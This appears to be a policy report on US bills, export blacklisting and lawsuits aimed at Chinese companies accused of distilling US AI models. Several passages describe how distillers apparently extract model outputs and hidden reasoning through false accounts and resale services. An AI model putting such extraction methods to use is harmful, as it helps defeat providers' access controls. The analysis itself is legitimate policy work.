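The nationality rule in the AI Cyber Defense Act does not reliably distinguish people who distill models from other users. A doctoral student in Beijing who uses Claude through a transfer station to measure how often it makes mistakes is a foreign person in a listed country and has evaded Anthropic's regional ban, but has not distilled anything. A company in London that opened a thousand false accounts to train a rival model would not be an entity of concern unless a company in one of the four listed countries directed it or NIST's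 director named it.

Two bills that would act against distillers cover only closed models, which avoids one of the three problems. The full title of the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026) refers to extracting "key technical features" of closed-source, US-owned models. That excludes gpt-oss-20b, the free OpenAI model that the agencies put on Moonshot's list. But taken alone, "key technical features" could include what a benchmark measures, so a court or agency would need a more precise definition to apply it.

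Defining an attack too broadly would also do more harm in these bills than in NIST's guidance, because companies can ignore the guidance, but a sanctions law could let the government freeze an innocent company's property.

### The bills of 2026

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Introduced or announced | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Bill Huizenga (R), John Moolenaar (R) | Identify distillers, list them publicly and allow penalties | 15 April | Approved by committee; no House vote known |
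| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | George Whitesides (D), Bob Latta (R); Senators Adam Schiff (D), Jim Banks (R) | Let AI companies cooperate on security | July | No vote known |
| BLADE Act (S. 5252) | Senators Bill Hagerty (R), Andy Kim (D), Tim Scott (R), Catherine Cortez Masto (D) | Deter foreign adversaries from extracting closed US models | 5 August | In committee; no vote known |
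| AI Cyber Defense Act | Pat Harrigan (R), George Whitesides (D) | Have NIST define distillation attacks and write voluntary guidance | 22 October | No vote known |

The first three bills predate the advisory. Congress has little time to pass any of the four, because bills still pending when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

H.R. 8283 is the most developed bill. Its official title is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), though it is sometimes called the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act. Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, called distillation "the latest frontier of Chinese economic coercion", according to PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0, IAPS noted.

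The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to assess which foreign entities had distilled closed US models, what methods they had used and whether their governments had helped. The department would also have to identify "fraudulent account network providers", which would include many transfer stations. A report to Congress would follow 30 days later, with yearly updates for three years, and the government would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". A committee of officials would then vote on whether to add each company to the Entity List. The president could also freeze a company's property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions.

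The bill still had not passed in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), a student article in the Brown Political Review, urged the government to pass it.

The Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act followed two accusations against Chinese companies. Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became a sponsor eight weeks after Anthropic's letter about Alibaba and two weeks after Kratsios accused Moonshot. The Office of Senator Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026) cited "recent news reports" of large-scale extraction by Chinese entities. The bill went to Scott's committee, which handles export controls and sanctions, so it should have had an easier start than most bills.

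The July bill on cooperation, which contains no penalties, would protect AI companies that share security information or, after giving written notice, jointly delay or limit the release of a high-risk model, according to the Office of Representative Whitesides. Harrigan co-sponsored it. The bill addresses the antitrust worry that has limited what the companies tell one another about distillers. Just Security thought narrow cooperation would probably survive a legal challenge anyway, but cautious company lawyers would slow it until the law was clearer. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, also argued for legislation to remove this doubt.

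Supporters of H.R. 8283 could also try to attach it to the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress nearly always passes and to which members add unrelated measures. In June, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs H.R. 8283, summarized the bill and argued for penalties. The same month, it joined a coalition letter asking for AI export controls in the defence bill, and FDD Action's head of government relations named distillation among the methods China was using to catch up.

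The House passed its defence bill, H.R. 8800, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, MeriTalk reported. That was seven weeks before the advisory. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* summarizes more than 250 floor amendments, none of them on distillation. Huizenga's amendment was about missile technology for Australia and Britain, and Moolenaar's were about construction in the Pacific and sensors on rail cars. Two others came closer to the subject, and the House adopted both by voice vote. Harrigan's gave priority to tracking Chinese AI capabilities, and Erin Houchin's ordered a review of how well AI data centres are protected against foreign spies.

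The full Senate had apparently not passed a version by mid-October, since *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's text. LawAI found that the committee drafts included provisions on adversaries' AI capabilities, a subject broad enough to include distillation. But no known clause in either chamber's version would punish distillation. Negotiators could still add one to the final text.

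### Penalties, guidance or no new law

The main argument for penalties is that defences alone leave laboratories with a strong financial incentive to distil. Harrigan told Johnson that a country can stay six to twelve months behind the United States by distilling, for "5 to 10%" of the cost. He gave no source for the figure, but if it is roughly right, it supports punishing distillers more than it supports the voluntary guidance in his own bill. If a capability cost $100 million to develop and $10 million to distil, defences that tripled the distiller's costs would still leave a saving of $70 million. Just Security likewise argued that private defences alone cannot change the incentive to distil, because Chinese laboratories gain a lot from it at very little cost.

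Harrigan also suspected that China was deliberately holding back its own investment until the US market faltered, and would then "leapfrog" American companies. The joint House report suggests that China is not holding back. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with support from state funds and subsidized computing power.

Supporters of both kinds of bill also say that slowing China down would leave more time for safety work. Whitesides said that every month gained could go into building safeguards, and Hansen made the same case for sanctions. The argument depends on US companies using the time for safety rather than to extend their lead, which neither kind of bill would require. In testimony before the advisory was issued, the Frontier Model Forum made a more direct safety argument, warning that distillation makes the cyber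 capabilities of frontier models more dangerous by spreading them. The Forum, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, declined to lobby for any particular policy.

Penalties would also hurt American businesses. If the government froze Alibaba's property, a US company that had built a product on Qwen might not know whether it could keep paying for hosting or rely on Qwen's licence. Cloud providers would have to screen customers for links to listed companies. Just Security acknowledged these costs and proposed long transition periods and exemptions. It also pointed out that distilled skills spread to other Chinese laboratories through open models and published methods, so a penalty on one company would not affect those laboratories. Z.AI, which the agencies accused of distilling GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, was already on the Entity List.

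The Center for Data Innovation supported the basic design of H.R. 8283 but wanted a narrower definition, a higher standard of evidence and protection for legitimate research. It also said better technical standards would help whether or not sanctions worked. IAPS also supported both approaches, proposing that NIST lead work on defences while the government considered penalties under existing laws. This proposal weakens the case for a new sanctions law, since the administration could act without one.

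H.R. 8283 would combine penalties with guidance, calling for published best practices and a confidential channel for companies to report attacks. The bill also requires an assessment, which may be more useful than its sanctions. According to Just Security, officials would have to examine what role distillation plays in each laboratory's development, the question on which the advisory was weakest. A company could then respond to a specific finding, and Congress could judge whether the penalty fitted the conduct. Even if the president signed the bill at the end of December, the assessment would not be due until the end of June 2027.

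## Export blacklisting and the penalties available for distillation

As of early December 2026, no US authority or company is known to have charged, sued, sanctioned or blacklisted any of the six companies for distillation. The US government has acted against some of them on other grounds, such as military ties, data security and the diversion of chips. US law offers several ways to act against distillation itself, but most work better against the use of false accounts than against training on a model's answers.

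### What an Entity List entry does

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls and maintains the Entity List. Anyone sending a listed company an item covered by US export rules needs a licence. The rules cover American goods, software and technology anywhere in the world, and some foreign products made with American technology. BIS first published the list in 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might help develop weapons of mass destruction, and later widened it to other threats to US security or foreign policy (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). Each entry states how BIS will treat licence applications. Under a "presumption of denial", it normally refuses them.

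A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides which companies go on the export blacklist. It adds a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024). Three departments can therefore list a company, and any one department can block its removal. The committee doesn't need a court's approval. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* gives the legal standard as "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so.

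Blacklisting can badly hurt a company that needs American chips, because suppliers must check the list before delivering them. Washington already restricts the most advanced chips for all Chinese buyers, so a listed company mainly loses what its competitors can still get. In January 2026, for example, the administration began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips to Chinese businesses case by case instead of presuming denial. A listed company would lose that chance to buy them.

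A company that needs only answers from Claude or GPT has much less to lose from blacklisting. When it queries a US model, only text comes back, while the chips and model stay where they are. BIS has traditionally treated the remote use of a computer as a service, not an export. A US provider might drop a listed customer anyway, but Anthropic already refuses all Chinese customers. A developer that buys through a transfer station also doesn't appear under its own name.

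Z.AI illustrates the difference. BIS listed the company, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military through AI. The distillation alleged against it came later.

### The listing of DeepSeek that did not happen

On 17 June 2026 Reuters reported that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. The administration had held off because it was wary of increasing tensions with Beijing. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the committee approved the listings in 2025. That was before Anthropic published its accusations in February 2026, and well before the advisory. A State Department official had publicly accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations, so a listing might not have been a penalty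 for distillation.

The administration is still not known to have blacklisted DeepSeek, despite Bessent's threat in July and the new public reason the advisory gave for doing so.

The administration was also cautious about a related rule. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) automatically applied its restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company, then suspended the rule for a year as part of the trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through 10 January 2027. In the meantime, listed companies can avoid the restrictions by using subsidiaries. Just Security cited research by the risk intelligence company Kharon, which found that listed Chinese technology companies had created new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

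### Apex and Megaspeed

On 23 November BIS added Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, one of the six companies, to the Entity List. It also added six firms tied to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026), this may have been the first Entity List entry for an Alibaba unit. US authorities had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed had sent restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026).

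BIS said it listed the seven companies because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced computing goods to unauthorized users. It did not cite distillation as a ground. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not say a diversion had occurred. The companies now need a licence for every item covered by US export rules, with a presumption of denial.

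Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and paid it up to nearly $474 million in advance that June, according to corporate records cited by Bloomberg. Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the money was a deposit on computing power that Alibaba would rent, a normal arrangement for new cloud companies that want a guaranteed customer before they buy chips. Alibaba could have used the chips over the internet while they stayed in South-East Asia, which would not have required anyone to divert them to China.

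Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. But BIS had alleged only a risk of diversion, and Alibaba didn't address Apex's payment to Megaspeed, which has denied wrongdoing, in its statement. Neither Liang nor ChinaTechNews reported a response from Beijing on 24 November, and no Chinese countermeasure over the listing is known.

Alibaba also promised to "seek all legal avenues", but it has few. It can ask the committee to remove Apex. Going to court is difficult because Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the usual judicial review. In 2022, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company.

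Alibaba has had more success against the Pentagon. In June 2026 the Pentagon put it on a separate list of "Chinese military companies", which must be updated at least once a year (Department of Defense, 2026). Alibaba sued, and in October a federal judge in California blocked part of the resulting restrictions, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网. The ruling concerned limits on lobbying, so it didn't settle whether Alibaba belonged on the list.

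### Penalties so far

| Company | Main US measures | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Removal order for federal civilian agencies, public since October 2026 | Data security |
| Alibaba | Pentagon list, June 2026; Entity List entry for Apex, November 2026 | Status as a "Chinese military company"; risk of chip diversion |
| Z.AI | Entity List, January 2025 | Help with military modernization |
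| Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun | None known | – |

Prosecutors have also concentrated on hardware. In one case, the Department of Justice charged three people with conspiring to divert servers containing US AI technology to China. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in the US in September 2025, but over its video generator's use of their film characters rather than distillation.

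As of May 2026, no published US court decision had dealt directly with distillation (Tishler, 2026, *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*). The practice extends beyond China. Elon Musk had just testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company, xAI, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

### Who owns a model's answers?

A distiller obtains answers from one model and trains another on them. *License to Distill*, by the investment firm Variant, argues that a US provider has much stronger claims over how a distiller got the answers than over the training. Variant thinks distillation is good for competition and invests accordingly, but other lawyers broadly agree with its assessment of the claims.

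Claims over the training are weak. To win on copyright, for example, a provider would have to prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the distiller copied protected expression. A distiller copies only the model's answers, and US copyright requires a human author, as the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in 2025 in a case about a computer-generated picture. An unedited answer therefore usually has no copyright owner, and Anthropic's terms give the customer any rights that do exist in Claude's answers.

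Variant considered two ways around this. A provider could argue that the answers are adapted from the model's parameters or from the collection of texts used to train it. But the training process, not a human author, sets the parameters, and other people own most of the texts.

Even if the provider held a valid copyright, the distiller could claim fair use, a defence on which US AI companies also rely. The provider's most helpful precedent is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, in which a court rejected a fair use defence from a start-up that had copied a legal publisher's case summaries to train a competing research tool. But Anthropic has successfully argued that training on books is fair use. If it argued for a narrower rule against a distiller, authors could use the same argument against Anthropic.

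### Breach of contract

To prove breach of contract, the provider must show that the customer accepted the terms, broke them and caused damage. In *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, Hulse, Newby and colleagues thought that unauthorized distillation would probably break the terms, but were unsure whether the available remedies would be enough.

One obstacle is that a contract binds only its parties. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* points out that a developer's status as a party becomes hard to establish when the developer uses layers of accounts and intermediaries. If a transfer station opens the accounts and sells the answers to Moonshot, for example, Anthropic's contract is with the transfer station. To sue Moonshot for breach, Anthropic would have to show that Moonshot and the transfer station had acted together.

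Another obstacle is preemption, the rule that federal copyright law displaces state-law claims, including contract claims, that are really about copying. When the social network X sued Bright Data, a company that had scraped its posts, the court accepted that X's terms bound Bright Data but still dismissed the contract claim, because the damage X alleged came from the copying and sale of data. A claim based on a ban on training could fail for the same reason. Rules against false names and shared accounts are safer because they concern conduct, but the provider then has to show that the access itself caused damage, which may be difficult if the distiller paid for every answer.

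When Reddit sued Anthropic for scraping its website, Anthropic argued that federal copyright law displaced Reddit's claims. In March 2026 a federal court disagreed and sent the case back to a state court. That decision would help Anthropic in a case against a distiller, but the distiller could quote Anthropic's own arguments in reply.

MOFCOM complained about unfair terms, and similar objections may arise under US antitrust law when a company sells to everyone on condition that nobody uses the product to compete. The distiller would have to prove harm to competition, which Variant thought difficult when customers can choose among several AI companies.

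### False accounts and computer fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, applies to people who access a computer without authorization. Breaking a service's terms of use is generally not enough to violate it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to see information on a computer does not break this law by using that information for a forbidden purpose. A developer who trains a rival model on answers obtained through a valid account in its own name is therefore probably safe from a computer fraud claim.

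Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, considered legal action most promising when a provider bans a developer who then returns under a false name. He cited *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials to get past an identity check on a state government website. The main difficulty is proving that the person behind the new account is the one the provider banned.

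A provider that sues under this law must also show at least $5,000 in "loss". Some courts count the cost of investigating an intrusion and strengthening defences, in which case a few days of engineers' time might be enough. Others require harm to the computers themselves, which may be hard to show because distillers mostly use capacity that the provider sells. Prosecutors don't face the loss requirement in the same way, but they still have to identify and catch a defendant.

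The table compares the two kinds of claim in three situations.

| How the developer got the answers | Breach of contract | Computer fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Through a paid account in its own name | Clear breach, but copyright law may displace the ban on training | Probably no claim |
| By buying them from a reseller | Mainly a claim against the reseller | Difficult unless the developer directed the reseller's access |
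| Through false accounts after a ban | Strong, if the provider can identify the developer | Strong, if the provider can identify the developer |

### Is a model's answer a trade secret?

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. To win a claim, the owner must also show that someone acquired, used or disclosed it wrongfully, for example through misrepresentation. Taking apart a fairly acquired product to learn how it works, known as reverse engineering, is lawful.

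The dispute is largely about whether *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 appeals court decision, applies to distillation. The defendants used a program to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the court held that taking so many by machine might still be improper. Tishler thought a court could easily apply this reasoning to distillation. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* argues that the reverse engineering defense protects someone who owns a product outright, but not a customer who accepts conditions and then breaks them. Sokhansanj thought the precedent a poor fit, because Compulife had a proprietary database and also accused the defendants of copying its software code.

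Sokhansanj has the stronger argument about ordinary answers. A distiller's use of false accounts may show that it acted improperly, but the provider still has to identify a secret, and it gives ordinary answers to every customer. Variant noted that no court has treated answers collected in bulk as a substitute for the secret parameters behind them.

Sokhansanj wrote in July that the trade-secret case would change if distillers could obtain a model's full non-public reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. According to OpenAI, operators extracted this kind of reasoning from its models that same month, and OpenAI linked a core group of them to Moonshot. If OpenAI can prove who was responsible, this may be the strongest trade-secret case any US AI company has described.

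It would still need to identify the secret precisely. A defendant might also say it had used the answers only to test its own model. Musk said in court that using other AI systems to validate one's own was "standard practice". Tishler pointed out that testing and distillation can look alike from outside, since both involve many structured queries.

PAIPA, the law behind October's sanctions, would let the president act against significant trade-secret theft without a trial. But it is unresolved whether a model's answers can be a trade secret, so Just Security preferred the Entity List and emergency sanctions powers. Sokhansanj worried that if the government called distillation trade-secret theft under PAIPA, the definition would spread to private lawsuits against other developers.

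### Export rules, cloud access and customer checks

A company can be added to the Entity List without settling who owns the answers. Just Security argued that the published evidence of false accounts already appeared to give BIS the "reasonable cause" it would need to list DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The main legal requirement is therefore easy to meet, but listing would have little effect on a company that can get answers through a reseller and computing power from abroad.

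BIS tried to restrict that computing power in November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

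The government does not need to prove distillation to enforce this rule, but it has to show what the supplier knew. The rule could slow distillers, because they need chips to train a student model on the answers they collect. It does not cover buying those answers. BIS also formally withdrew a January 2025 control on exporting the parameters of some AI models. The Trump administration had never enforced that control, which would not have covered the answers either.

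Identity rules would address the problem more directly. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making US cloud companies verify their foreign customers, though no final rule is known. The proposal covered companies that rent out computing power, so it would have to extend to everyone who sells access to a model. A regulator would then have to prove only that a provider had failed to make the required checks, not who had trained on which model's outputs. But a reseller with convincing documents could still pass the checks and sell access to customers the provider had not identified.

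### Enforcing a judgment in China

Winning a distillation case in an American court would not be enough to make a Chinese company pay, and Variant described such claims as a right without a remedy. China and the United States have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments. Chinese courts have occasionally enforced American commercial judgments on the basis of reciprocity, but they can refuse if they find that a judgment conflicts with China's sovereignty, security or public interest. They would probably raise that objection to a distillation judgment, since MOFCOM has already called the accusations baseless and US companies' terms unfair.

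Even before that, evidence would be hard to get, because the records that show whether a company trained on Claude's answers are mostly in China. The country's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored there to a foreign court without official approval. An American judge could penalize a company for withholding the records but could not search its servers.

A US judgment is easier to enforce against a company with property outside China. Alibaba has a parent company in the Cayman Islands and subsidiaries in Singapore, so a US provider could try to enforce a judgment there. A researcher in Beijing has much less reason to worry about an American indictment, provided he never travels to a country that might extradite him.

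These difficulties may explain why US providers have closed accounts and lobbied Washington instead of suing. A lawsuit would also let the defendant demand the provider's records, and a loss could establish that training on a model's answers is lawful. The companies have not given these reasons publicly.

### Would penalties deter distillation?

To make distillation more costly for Chinese companies, Just Security proposed penalties in three phases. The US government would first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. It would then use emergency powers to stop US cloud companies from renting them computing power for training, and to freeze the property of individual researchers, managers and resellers involved. Last, it would freeze the property of the companies themselves. At each phase, the government would state what the companies had to do to have the penalties lifted.

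Sokhansanj thought sanctions might work better as punishment or foreign policy than as a way to stop distillation. He wanted CAISI to first study how much distillation contributes to dangerous capabilities. He noted that DeepSeek's models were among China's strongest, although Anthropic had attributed relatively few exchanges to the company. If distillation contributes little, penalties for it would have little effect on China's progress.

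Open-weight releases limit what any penalty can achieve. Once Moonshot has published Kimi K3, the US government cannot recall the copies. An Entity List entry would restrict exports to Moonshot but would not stop Americans from using its model. American developers can also distil open Chinese models, as Variant said the start-up Thinking Machines had done for its Inkling model. Some of Claude's skills could therefore reach Anthropic's American competitors even if they never open an Anthropic account.

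The advisory might make it riskier to build on distilled open models. Under US trade-secret law, someone can be liable for using a secret if they "had reason to know" that another person had obtained it improperly. Tishler asked whether that could apply to a start-up that builds on a distilled open model without knowing its origin. Such a start-up would find it harder to plead ignorance now that three agencies have publicly accused six named companies. It would still have a good defence if courts decided that a model's answers are not trade secrets.

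Resellers could weaken penalties by hiding the developer, and Variant expected Chinese laboratories to keep finding ways to get access whatever US companies did. But resellers could also make penalties more effective, because a reseller that depends on foreign banks or card payments may be easier to hurt than a Chinese laboratory. That is why Just Security wanted sanctions to cover the people who run these services.

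Z.AI's alleged distillation after its listing is weak evidence that listing doesn't deter distillation, because BIS had listed the company for military reasons and had not offered to remove it if it stopped distilling. A penalty is more likely to change a company's behaviour if the company knows what the penalty is for and how to end it. The Entity List is poorly suited to giving companies a clear way to end the penalty, since a single department can block a removal.

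Beijing could also retaliate. Just Security expected it to restrict exports of critical minerals, because US AI companies do little business in China that Beijing could threaten directly. The United States has hardly any domestic capacity to separate heavy rare earths, so a penalty meant to protect AI companies could end up harming American manufacturers.
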